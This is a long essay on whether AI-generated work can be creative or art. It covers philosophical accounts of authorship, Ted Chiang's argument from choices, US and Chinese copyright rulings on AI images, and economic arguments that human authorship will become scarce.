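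Cropley said that a language model "never will" produce something truly original. According to a table in Runco and Dekel (2024), in *Human creativity vs AI creativity*, AI can produce original outputs but "lacks true novelty". Both claims are now false as general claims about models. The proof can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before. Learning from existing work therefore doesn't by itself prevent a system from making something new. An argument that models can't make original *art* has to rest on something particular to art.

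There is at least one such difference. Lean can confirm that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct without having any taste, and experts had agreed for decades that the problem was worth solving. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long. In a dialogue on the Computational Complexity blog, loosely based on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow and his co-author Bill Gasarch both admit that they haven't read it. The proof is correct whether or not anyone reads it, but a novel can't succeed without readers. Mathematicians also keep track of open problems, while songwriters have no comparable list of songs that people want written.

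The lack of a checker also makes models harder to train. A developer can let a model attempt a proof thousands of times and reward only the attempts that pass. For poems, the reward has to come from people, who disagree, or from a model that imitates their ratings. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tried to avoid this problem by training models on Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue that must link several words on a board and avoid the rest. "Platform", for example, could link chair, altar and stage. Inventing a clue takes some creativity, and the guesses show whether the clue worked. The largest of their three models improved modestly on eight of ten creativity tests, while the two smaller ones became better at reasoning but less creative. So training on a checkable word game can make a model somewhat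 more creative at other tasks, but not reliably.

In the same dialogue, Fortnow says that "AI might make a good mathematician but a great artist it is not". He doesn't argue for this claim, and the theorems neither support nor refute it.

### "Artificial creativity"

Mark Runco, who co-wrote the 2012 statement of the standard definition, has since become one of the leading opponents of applying it to machines. In the abstract of a 2023 article, he proposes the name "artificial creativity" for AI output that is original and effective but lacks authenticity and intentionality. In a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, Runco (2025) defines authenticity as honest self-expression and argues that a model has no self to express. He defines intentionality as deliberate choice, as when a writer rejects the first idea and keeps looking. He adds that people find their own problems out of interest, while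 a model produces hypotheses only when prompted.

Runco compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water as a swimmer does but makes no decisions. Describing its propeller wouldn't help anyone learn to swim. Runco is a psychologist who wants to explain and teach creativity, so he cares how the result comes about. A teacher has the same reason to prefer a student's clumsy but independent essay to a polished one from a chatbot.

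Runco agrees that this changes the definition, and writes that if AI can satisfy the old one, it "must be too liberal". Philosophers were already asking for intention before generative models existed, and Gaut published the spilled-paint example in 2010, so that requirement was not devised to exclude AI. A better objection is that the new conditions exclude too much. Michelangelo painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling at the prompting of Pope Julius II, and Samuel Johnson wrote *Rasselas* in 1759 to pay for his mother's funeral. Runco could answer that both still made deliberate choices and expressed something of themselves. But then a model can't be disqualified for being prompted or lacking inner motivation, only for lacking deliberate choice or self-expression.

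Pearson and colleagues object that people already call AI creative. They count the phrase "creative AI" in books and news and find it has become much more common since about 2017. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, some of the sentences containing the phrase may deny that creative AI is possible. Their stronger point is that several philosophers call AI creative while stating that it has no intentions, so those philosophers at least are not mistaking it for a person.

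Runco and his opponents could agree on every fact about how a model wrote a song and still disagree about whether to call it creative. They disagree about whether self-expression is part of creativity or a separate merit, which Dutton calls expressive authenticity. If it is separate, a song's originality depends only on how it compares with earlier songs. A judge would still need to know those earlier songs or, to tell whether the song is new for the model, the training data.

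Scholars already judge old works without knowing their makers' motives. Nobody knows who composed *Beowulf* or why, but critics still argue about how original it is by comparing it with other Old English verse. They all assume that there was a poet. On the product-first view, their judgments of the poem's originality would not have to change if that assumption turned out to be false. Runco would say that, in that case, they had been wrong to call it creative.

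## The view that art needs a human author, and how much of the work that author must do

Runco's two extra conditions for creativity, deliberate choice and self-expression, have a long history in philosophy. Some philosophers hold that creativity is something an agent does, and others that art expresses what its maker feels. On either view, a song with no human author lacks something, however good it sounds. But for almost every AI song, a person wrote the prompt and threw out the failures, so people who hold these views also have to say how much of the work that person must do to count as its author.

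### Agency and expression

Berys Gaut thinks the visitor who knocks paint onto a canvas isn't creative because they didn't exercise the right sort of agency. In "The Philosophy of Creativity" (2010), he says this agency requires a purpose, some understanding of the task, judgment in applying any rules, and the ability to evaluate the result. A potter at work has all four. She means to make a bowl, knows how wet clay behaves, decides when the wall is thin enough, and can tell a good bowl from a poor one.

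A person using a model can meet these conditions more easily than a model working alone. A woman who asks a music generator for a song about her grandmother, rejects forty versions and keeps one has a purpose and evaluates the results. She may know little about harmony, but that is true of many songwriters. It is also less obvious than it was in 2010 that software lacks all four. An AI agent that drafts a proof, finds a gap and tries another route behaves as though it had a purpose and could judge its own work. Gaut could reply that the purpose came from the user, but painters on commission also work to somebody else's purpose. He would have to show that the agent has no purposes of its own in some fuller sense, which depends more on what sort of mind it has, if any, than on anything about art.

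The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood based his account of art on feeling instead. In *The Principles of Art* (1938) he separated art from craft. A carpenter knows a table's dimensions before sawing the wood, but a poet, on Collingwood's account, starts with a feeling she can't yet identify and finds out what it is by writing the poem. He also separated expressing a feeling from describing it. Saying "I am furious" classes the speaker's anger with everyone else's, while expressing the anger picks out what is particular to it.

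A prompt such as "a melancholy ballad about ageing, with sparse piano" describes a kind of feeling and a kind of song, and thousands of songs would fit it. So on Collingwood's view, a user who writes that prompt and accepts the first result hasn't expressed anything yet. A user who knows exactly what she wants and keeps prompting until she gets it is closer to the carpenter. But if she hears the thirtieth version and realizes that the song should be angry, not sad, she has found out something about her own feeling, as the poet does. Collingwood couldn't object that she made none of the song by hand, because he thought a composer who had finished a tune in his head had already made the work of art.

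### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that art "results from making a lot of choices". A writer chooses almost every word, so he estimates that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, though he admits this is an oversimplification. A user who writes a 100-word prompt makes about 100. If a program turns that prompt into a 10,000-word story, it has to make the other 99 per cent of the choices. It can average the choices other writers have made, which gives bland prose, or imitate one writer, which gives prose that is derivative in the everyday sense.

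The claim about averaging has the same problem as other arguments from likelihood, because a program that samples doesn't write the average. Chiang also wrote at a time when he could call chatbots' fiction "terrible". But his main point, that small choices matter as much as large ones, would hold even if chatbots wrote better fiction. He doubts that a good thriller would still grip anyone if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same. He says novelists often meet people who offer them a great idea in return for half the proceeds, as if writing the sentences were a chore that came afterwards.

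Critics have objected to measuring art by the number of choices. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2025) applies the count to a painting by Georges Seurat, in which each of perhaps 220,000 dabs of paint would be a choice. No one thinks that twice as many dabs would make it twice the work of art. Marcel Duchamp made very few choices when he bought a urinal in 1917, signed it with a false name and submitted it to an exhibition. Museums credit Sol LeWitt with wall drawings that other people made from his short instructions. A few exceptions don't refute Chiang, who offers a generalization and not a definition, but they do suggest that what the choices determine matters more than how many there are.

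A harder test is a user who makes hundreds of revisions. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an operatic scene he had made with the image generator Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the picture, sets out his account of how he did it. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He picked ones to vary, settled on one he found acceptable, repaired flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result. If each prompt changed ten words, he made more than 6,000 choices by Chiang's method of counting, which isn't far short of the story. (The figure of ten is invented, because Allen refused to show the Office his prompts.)

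Chiang more or less accepts this. He discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model, to get the twenty he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang says someone who could steer a picture with tens of thousands of words of instructions would "deserve to be called an artist". So his argument rules out only art made with AI and little effort. He restated it in Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), describing the technology's premise as low effort in and high quality out.

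But Miller's 100,000 images are weaker evidence of control than they seem. He generated about 5,000 for each one he showed. Picking one image out of 5,000 provides only as much information as answering twelve or thirteen yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the number of images left. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of English prose carries roughly as much information as one such answer, so the final pick provided about as much as a dozen letters of a novel. Allen picked one image out of four at each of 624 steps, which comes to at most about 1,250 answers, or some two hundred words. Choosing takes stamina and taste, and one of those answers may decide whether the picture is any good, but the model still determines nearly everything in it.

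Giving instructions can determine far more of a work than choosing among outputs, provided the model follows them. If a user writes "move the lamp to the left and leave the rest alone" and only the lamp moves, her instruction determined its position. A better measure than Chiang's would therefore be the number of features in the finished work that are there because somebody wanted them. A user who wrote one careful prompt might score higher on that measure than one who generated six hundred outputs.

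Chiang doubted that companies would ever sell tools for this kind of control, because the selling point of generative tools is that people get out far more than they put in. He found it hard even to imagine a program that would turn 100,000 words of prompts into a novel of 100,000 different words. Language models now accept prompts of that length, and image tools let users redraw one corner of a picture or start from their own sketch. His commercial point has held up better, since most people who generate a picture presumably still type one line.

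The Common Reader, a literary blog that rejects Chiang's whole essay, separates three arguments in it, about choice, effort and communication. In the argument about communication, Chiang points out that a sincere "I'm sorry" is worth having even though it is unoriginal and involves hardly any choices. ChatGPT can output "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. In his view it isn't using language at all, because language requires an intention to communicate. He recalls a Google advertisement from the 2024 Olympics in which a father has a chatbot write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Viewers hated the advertisement because the point of such a letter is that the girl wrote it, and nobody expected her to write well.

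This argument is better than the one from choices, and partly conflicts with it. Sincerity requires that someone mean what they send, which is a much easier requirement to meet than making 10,000 choices. People send shop-bought greeting cards after making one choice, which card to buy, and as Chiang says, nobody minds as long as the sender doesn't copy out the verse by hand and pretend to have composed it. A daughter who generates fifty songs and sends her father the one that fits, telling him how she made it, has communicated with him in much the same way, even if the song is poor.

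### Meaning without an author

Two schools of criticism reject the idea that a work's meaning depends on what its author had in mind. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued against this idea in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), which became a central text of the New Criticism, an American school that concentrated on the words on the page. They argued that a poet's intention is evident in the poem if he achieved it and is no guide to the poem if he didn't. For example, when T. S. Eliot's Prufrock hears mermaids singing, a critic might wonder whether Eliot was alluding to a line by John Donne. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that if the critic wrote to Eliot and asked, his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

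Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He called a text "a tissue of quotations" from countless parts of a culture, and said its unity lies in the reader. He was describing human writing, including Balzac's. Emily Bender and her colleagues later described language models in similar terms, but as a criticism.

Defenders of AI writing can take a good deal from both, though less from Wimsatt and Beardsley than it seems. Wimsatt and Beardsley assumed that the words of a poem "come out of a head, not out of a hat". They denied only that critics should judge a poem by its author's intention. In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone on a beach who finds a stanza of Wordsworth's in the sand, and then sees a wave leave the next stanza below it. They argued that either someone intended the marks, or the marks are not words and only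 happen to look like them. Chiang makes much the same argument when he claims that ChatGPT doesn't use language.

The beach is an imperfect comparison because a model's sentences, unlike marks left by waves, depend on billions of sentences that people meant. Readers also follow a chatbot's story without trouble. *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* (Vlaad, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Queen's University in Ontario, explains how they might do so. Vlaad calls such works "Artificial Texts" and says that they have a curator, who discovers the text, instead of an author, who creates it. The thesis finds that only one theory tying literary meaning to intention can account for these texts. On that theory, the reader imagines an author and infers what that author would most plausibly have meant.

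On this account, the father on the porch fully understood "Another Day Old". He heard it as an old man's song about being old, which is the best reading of it, and that reading didn't become wrong when he learned that Eddie Dalton was invented. An imagined author is enough for interpretation but not for expressive authenticity, because if only an imagined person has a feeling, no one has it. So Barthes and the critics of the intentional fallacy answer the claim that AI writing is meaningless, but they don't answer Collingwood's claim about expression.

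### The person using the model

The other reply accepts that art needs an author but says the author of AI-generated art is the person using the model, just as a photograph's author is the person with the camera. Chiang suspects that early photography didn't look like art because nobody could see what choices it involved. Over time people learned how much a photographer decides, and anyone who compares a professional's pictures with an amateur's can see the difference. He thinks a text prompt is too short to contain that much choice.

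The camera comparison works better for some uses of AI than for others. A photographer chooses where to stand, when to press the shutter and what to leave out, and the camera records what is in front of it. Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus*, which Vlaad discusses as conceptual art, shows generated tulips that become more diseased as the price of bitcoin rises, recalling the Dutch tulip bubble of the seventeenth century. Ridler photographed thousands of tulips herself to train the model and decided how the generated tulips would change and why, so it would be strange to say that the work has no author. A person who types "a knight fights a dragon" decides only what a customer decides when ordering a painting.

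Philosophers haven't settled who the author is in the cases between. According to Vlaad, scholars hesitate to name the AI as author, and they are almost as reluctant to name the user. Some propose a form of shared authorship. Vlaad holds that some of these works have no author at all, but that needn't stop them from being art. Vlaad argues that some AI images count as artworks on current philosophical accounts of art. The main example is *The Electrician*, a black-and-white image of two women that Boris Eldagsen made with DALL-E 2. It won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in 2023, and Eldagsen turned down the prize because the image wasn't a photograph.

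Vlaad doesn't think much of most AI art, though. The thesis argues that the popular images that fill social media are better understood as bad art than as something other than art. People who say "that isn't art" often seem to mean that it is lazy or ugly, and those complaints only make sense if ordinary artistic standards apply. Defenders who prove that a picture is art have also done little to show that it is worth looking at.

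If the user of a model has become a sort of curator, we might expect users to notice. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), three psychologists at the University of Essex, asked 651 people who use AI at least twice a week to recall two of their own creative works, one made alone and one made with AI. Most had written something or made visual art, and most hadn't earned money from it. For each work, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I felt authentic". People in the second and third studies also rated how much love the work contained.

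| Average rating | Study 1 (201 people, US) | Study 2 (250, UK) | Study 3 (200, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, made alone | 6.14 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Authenticity, made with AI | 4.95 | 4.97 | 5.30 |
| Love, made alone | not asked | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| Love, made with AI | not asked | 3.92 | 4.69 |

The gaps are large and recur in all three samples. In the second study, the gap in love was more than three times the gap in quality, so people thought their AI-assisted work was nearly as good as work they made alone but felt much less attached to it. They also reported more guilt about it, though very little on average (1.84 out of 7, against 1.41 for work made alone). The average authenticity score for AI-assisted work was still above the midpoint of 4.

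Carson and colleagues believe that AI work feels less authentic because it contains less of the maker's love. In their second study, differences in ratings of love statistically accounted for about 55 per cent of the authenticity gap, more than differences in effort, uniqueness, quality or expense. But the influence could run the other way, since people who felt inauthentic might have rated the work as less loving for that reason. In the third study, the researchers tried to change love directly. Some people read a passage about the passion that goes into creative work and others read one about how routine it can be. Both groups then described parts of the work they had made alone that matched their passage. Their ratings of love barely differed (5.97 and 5.64, a gap that could easily be chance), so the study couldn't show whether love affects authenticity.

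The design also leaves open whether AI caused the gap, because people were not assigned to use AI or work without it. They may use it for work they care less about, such as a flyer for a school fair, and write a wedding poem themselves. In the second study, 59 people recalled craft or hobby projects made alone, but only 25 recalled any made with AI, and people may well put more love into such projects than into most other work. Carson and colleagues chose to study remembered work because they doubted that anyone would put love into a laboratory task. That worry is reasonable, but an experiment could still assign people to write a birthday poem for someone they love, with or without AI.

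People who said that AI had played a bigger part in a work felt slightly less authentic about it, with a correlation of −0.13. The reported size of AI's part therefore explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in how authentic people felt. Carson and colleagues suggest that any use of AI lowers the feeling. The correlation may also be weak because people are poor judges of how much the AI did.

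Self-reports are the right evidence for how making something felt, since only the maker knows, but they can't establish that the work expresses its maker. Some songwriters have filled albums with heartfelt songs that convey nothing to a listener, and others have quickly written a classic for money. The ratings also don't show whether an audience would notice that the love was missing, though listeners plainly care about the mind they believe is behind a song.

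### Where copyright law draws the line

American copyright law protects "original works of authorship", and courts have found two separate requirements in that phrase. One is originality, which is a much lower standard in law than in criticism. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in *Feist* (1991) that the necessary creativity is "extremely low". Originality also requires that the work be the author's own and not a copy. If two poets who had never heard of each other wrote the same poem, both poems would be original in law. The law therefore requires only a small amount of something like what Boden calls P-creativity.

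The other requirement is a human author. American courts have refused copyright for photographs a monkey took, for messages supposedly from divine beings, and for a wildflower garden whose form depended too much on nature. The two requirements are independent, so a monkey's photograph can't be copyrighted however striking it is.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested whether copyright requires a human author by naming his software, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author of an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, reasoning that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. For instance, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills,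 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler had said that the machine worked on its own, the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that a person who uses AI as an aid keeps full copyright, and that a person who edits or arranges generated material can own the edits and the arrangement. But with current tools, it found, prompts alone don't give the user enough control to count as the author. The Office treats the person prompting much as the law treats someone who commissions a sculpture. In a 1980s case, a charity that had conceived a statue and given the sculptor detailed suggestions didn't become its author by doing so.

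To show what it meant by control, the Office asked a generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe over the Sunday paper. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) lists details in the image that the Office hadn't requested, including the cat's breed, its pose, the clothes under the robe and a stray human hand. The Office thinks that revising the prompt doesn't give the user control. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's description of the user as "re-rolling" the dice, which means sifting through results rather than instructing the generator. The effort of revising doesn't count either, because *Feist* had already held that hard work doesn't create a copyright by itself.

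An obvious objection is that artists have always used accidents. National Law Review notes that many artists turn small random acts into parts of the picture, and mentions Jackson Pollock. The U.S. Copyright Office had considered Pollock and answered that he was still mainly responsible for carrying out the idea, however the paint fell. That seems right about Pollock, who could see where each throw landed and choose the next one, but it is less clear that every prompter is different. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that sufficiently detailed prompts should make the user an author. The Office's rule depends on how closely software follows instructions, which keeps changing, and the Office itself accepts that tools might one day follow them closely enough to change its mind.

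Jason Allen is now asking a court to reject the rule. He applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in September 2022 without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office found out from the press. It offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath. He declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued in September 2024. According to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. In his August 2025 motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he also argues that nobody could call the work "garden variety" when it "literally won a state art competition". The prize is evidence of originality, which he barely needs, but it doesn't show whether he or Midjourney determined what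 the picture looks like.

Allen compares AI to the camera, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports. In 1884 a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing what Sarony had done before the exposure, such as posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and drawing out the expression he wanted. The ruling supports Allen's case in that a machine's involvement doesn't defeat copyright, but it also weakens his case because Sarony could point to things in the picture that he had put there.

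The U.S. Copyright Office asked the court in January 2026 to uphold its refusal, and Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) listed the case as pending on 28 May. A ruling may settle less than either side hopes, because the judge has to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful on the record the Office had, and Allen kept his prompts out of that record. The Office also says he could probably have registered the picture with a disclaimer, and that it has registered thousands of works made with AI. Organizations that label books as human-written face a similar decision about what qualifies, with no statute to guide them.

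A Chinese court decided the other way on similar facts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court heard a claim by Li, who had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger had removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court treated the model as Li's tool. It found that he had shaped the picture enough to be its author by choosing and ordering his prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting the results until he was satisfied. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

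The Beijing court counted as authorship much of what the US Copyright Office dismisses as re-rolling the dice. Under the Office's rule, Li's picture would probably have belonged to nobody, so the blogger could have used it without paying. Joralemon (2026), in *The OnlyFans Economy*, points out that a great deal of commercially valuable AI output enters the public domain this way as soon as it is created.

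## The case that human authorship becomes the scarce good

Anyone may copy a picture that nobody owns, and a generator can make another like it in seconds. Some economists think human artists could gain from this, because when one thing becomes abundant, people tend to spend more on whatever is still hard to get.

In *What will be scarce?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas compares AI with the mechanization of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, although Americans eat more. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make many more goods cheap, and spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers are partly paying for a person's involvement. He counts nursing, teaching and art in this sector. He relies on estimates that rising incomes, not changing prices, caused more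 than 75 per cent of earlier shifts of this kind. So his argument requires AI to make art buyers richer, which depends on who receives the gains.

It also requires buyers to want a human maker even when the work is no better. They might want one for several reasons.

### Status and costly effort

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten or twenty dollars, with a machine-made one that worked just as well and was worth ten or twenty cents. He thought that much of the pleasure people take in the silver spoon's beauty is really pleasure in its expense. If the owner learned that it was a clever imitation, he guessed, its value to them would fall by 80 or 90 per cent, even though it looked the same. On this view, cheap AI pictures make a commissioned portrait a better way to show off wealth.

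Effort can also show care, which is more attractive than wealth. According to signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, an action reveals a hidden quality only if people who lack that quality wouldn't find the action worth imitating. Someone who spends ten hours on a wedding poem shows that they care about the couple, because an indifferent guest wouldn't give up ten hours. An AI-generated poem takes a minute, so either guest could send one. A polished poem then reveals very little about its sender, less than a clumsy one that is plainly the guest's own. The effort of writing a poem shows care only if the couple can tell that the guest wrote it.

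Imas adds a third motive, wanting something because other people can't have it. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned some others, chosen at random, wouldn't be allowed to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas thinks bidders assumed a machine could always produce another.

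These were physical prints, which a gallery can limit to a single copy. A novelist wants to sell as many copies as possible, and readers often enjoy a book more when their friends have read it too. So exclusivity probably helps painters far more than novelists or recording artists.

### Contact with a particular person

The critic Walter Benjamin argued in the 1930s that an original work of art has an "aura", which comes from its unique existence in one place and its history there. A photograph of a cathedral lacks this aura. Benjamin thought it made no sense to ask for the authentic print of a photograph, since a negative can produce any number of prints. An AI image is an even clearer case, because the file on the user's screen is no more original than any copy of it.

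In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested why people value originals and found two reasons. People see an original as the result of a unique creative performance, and they value the artist's physical contact with it, almost as though that contact left something of the artist in the work. Newman and Bloom later found a similar pattern in celebrity auctions, where John F. Kennedy's belongings sold for more if people thought he had touched them a lot.

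Authors don't handle the paperbacks that readers buy, so physical contact can't explain why readers might prefer a novel written by a human. Readers may instead value the sense of a mind behind the book, but that is easier to imitate than a physical trace of the author, as listeners who believed Eddie Dalton was human discovered.

The Kennedy example also suggests that "human authorship" is too broad a name for the scarce good. Millions of people write songs, many of them for nothing, and few listeners would pay extra for a song just because a human wrote it. Bidders at that auction wanted something that had belonged to Kennedy, and would not have accepted another man's golf clubs instead. If buyers want contact with a particular person, then AI raises the relative value of work by people the public already cares about, and does little for an unknown songwriter.

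### Live presence

William Baumol and William Bowen explained the economics of live performance in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). A half-hour quintet takes five players a combined two and a half hours of labour, as it did in Mozart's time. Suppose factory workers become twice as productive and their pay doubles. The labour cost of each factory product stays the same, but the concert's doubles if the musicians' pay rises as much. So live music becomes more expensive relative to everything that machines help to make, including recordings.

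Rising costs don't mean rising demand, though. Baumol and Bowen worried about orchestras because they expected costs to grow faster than ticket sales, leaving a gap for donors and governments to fill. But according to Korn Ferry's *What a great experience*, the share of US consumer spending that goes to live experiences has risen 70 per cent in the last 40 years, while recorded entertainment became very cheap.

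Live performance is the clearest form of scarcity in this argument, because most audiences still expect the singer to be there and a human singer can't be in two halls at once. Concerts can be partly automated, as in London, where digital avatars of the four members of ABBA have performed with a live band since 2022. This scarcity gives less protection to novelists, illustrators and film composers, since few people buy tickets to watch them work.

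### Human work as training material

AI companies might become buyers of human work. Models deteriorate if they train only on their own output, so human work could become valuable training data as the internet fills with generated text. Its price would probably rise as a result.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Market Design for AI*. They treat each human work as an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a user's request. Creators decide how much effort to put into making their estimates accurate, and an AI firm buys the estimates and combines them. But human works resemble one another, so they tend to share the same errors.

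A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that each work supplies one unit of precision, and that the errors in any two works have a correlation of ρ. Then N works together supply

precision = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), a hundred works supply a hundred units. If ρ is one half, ten works supply about 1.8 units and a hundred supply 1.98, and the total never exceeds 2, however many works are added. The hundredth work adds about 0.0002 units, so an AI firm that already has the other ninety-nine would lose almost nothing by refusing to pay for it. The firm can make the same argument to each of the hundred creators, even though it may be unable to do without their works as a group.

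Farboodi and colleagues model creators who have full property rights and can bargain with the AI firm at no cost, yet the combined quality is still half of what would be best for society. Part of this shortfall comes from assuming a single AI firm, since a buyer with no rivals holds prices down even when works are unrelated. In a second version, creators follow a common fashion to different degrees. Those who follow it closely put in nearly their ideal amount of effort, but the most original put in only about half of theirs. The AI firm underpays original creators more relative to what their extra effort would contribute, though it may not pay them a lower rate. Farboodi and colleagues suspect that original creators would eventually leave and that the AI models would then get worse, but they haven't yet proved this.

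Their model suits a repair manual better than a poem, because a poem isn't an estimate of a correct answer. It also leaves out creators who sell directly to the public, as most novelists and musicians do. But the payments Joralemon describes are consistent with the model's main point. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, earned $104 million in 2023 by licensing its archive to AI developers. In an analysis of payments to 58 of its photographers, the median was $0.007 per image. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth up to $250 million over five years, and American newsroom staff generally get no share of such deals. A buyer is likely to notice if the owner of a very large archive refuses to sell.

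### How a premium can survive in a shrinking market

Even if buyers value human origin, sellers may not profit much from it. A small model shows why. Suppose each buyer wants one song. AI songs are free. A human song is just as good to listen to and costs 2 dollars to supply. Each buyer values a song's human origin at θ dollars, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across buyers. A single human seller chooses a price, p.

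1. A buyer chooses the human song if its origin is worth at least the price, so θ has to be p or more.
2. The share of people who buy it is therefore (10 − p) ÷ 10.
3. The seller makes p − 2 on each sale, so the profit per potential buyer is (p − 2) × (10 − p) ÷ 10.
4. This is zero at a price of 2, where there is no margin, and at 10, where there are no customers. It is highest halfway between them, at 6.

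At that price, 40 per cent of people buy the human song, so the profit is $4 × 0.4 = $1.60 per potential buyer.

Now suppose AI songs improve until everyone finds them worth 2 dollars more than the human song, leaving origin aside. A buyer chooses the human song only if θ is at least p + 2. The share who buy it falls to (8 − p) ÷ 10, and the profit becomes (p − 2) × (8 − p) ÷ 10. The best price is 5, halfway between 2 and 8. At that price, only 30 per cent of people buy the human song, and the profit is 3 × 0.3, or 0.9.

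The same steps give the result for an earlier time, when AI songs were no better than human ones and cost 2 dollars each.

| | AI song costs 2 | AI song is free | AI song is free and better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price for the human song | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Price gap between human and AI songs | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Share who buy the human song | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Profit per potential buyer | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

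When AI songs become free, the price gap grows from 5 to 6 dollars, but the seller has a lower price, fewer customers and less profit. The wider gap doesn't mean that human origin has become more valuable, because nobody's θ has changed. When AI songs then improve, the seller can still charge 5 dollars against a free rival, but loses a quarter of the remaining customers and 44 per cent of the profit. If the AI song's lead reached 8 dollars, the seller would have no customers.

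The scarcity argument could still be right if AI makes people care more about human origin. To bring the profit back to 1.6 in the last column, the upper limit of θ would have to rise from 10 to about 13.2, so that the average buyer valued human origin about a third more. That change in taste is large but not absurd. Competition between human sellers is a more serious problem. If many of them offered songs that buyers regarded as interchangeable, they would push the price down to 2. Then 60 per cent of people would buy human songs even in the last column, but no seller would make a profit. A singer with devoted fans is like the single seller, but most musicians probably face something closer to this competition.

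### What OnlyFans sells

Joralemon's main example of people paying for human origin is OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. Subscribers spent about $7.2 billion there in 2024, of which creators received $5.8 billion, according to RTÉ (2025). Joralemon cites an estimate that AI-generated adult content would be a $2.5 billion market in 2025. OnlyFans's revenue still grew by 10 per cent in the year to November 2025, according to Benzinga's *OnlyFans Owner Took More Than $700 Million in Dividends Before His Death* (2026). Free pornography was abundant long before AI, so subscribers must be paying for something besides the pictures.

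Joralemon argues that OnlyFans subscribers pay for provenance, the verified knowledge that they are dealing with a particular person. The company checks creators' identities, marks videos to trace leaks, and has copies removed from other sites. Copyright is still useful here, but mainly for protecting access to the person. Subscribers' spending fits this account. Ball, in *Breaking Down OnlyFans' Stunning Economics*, calculates that one-off purchases accounted for 88 per cent of the growth in spending between 2021 and 2023, and subscriptions for the rest. Hiru News (2026) reports that the site encourages fans to send personal messages and ask for custom photos and videos.

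But the person answering those messages is often somebody else. Marshall, Szep and So report in *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* that many performers rely on hired "chatters" to impersonate them, and that some agencies now use AI software for this. Two former subscribers from Illinois have sued, saying they would have paid less or not subscribed if they had known, according to Court Watch's *OnlyFans sued after two guys realized they might not actually be talking*. Their complaint supports Joralemon's view of what subscribers want, but weakens his claim that the site supplies it. OnlyFans can verify who owns an account more easily than who writes its messages.

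There is also a market for performers who don't exist. Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026) estimates that Fanvue, an OnlyFans rival that allows wholly synthetic creators, reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, up 150 per cent in a year. Fanvue has human creators too, so the synthetic ones earned only part of this. The amount is small next to OnlyFans's revenue, but it shows that some customers will pay when there is no real person, or without asking whether there is one.

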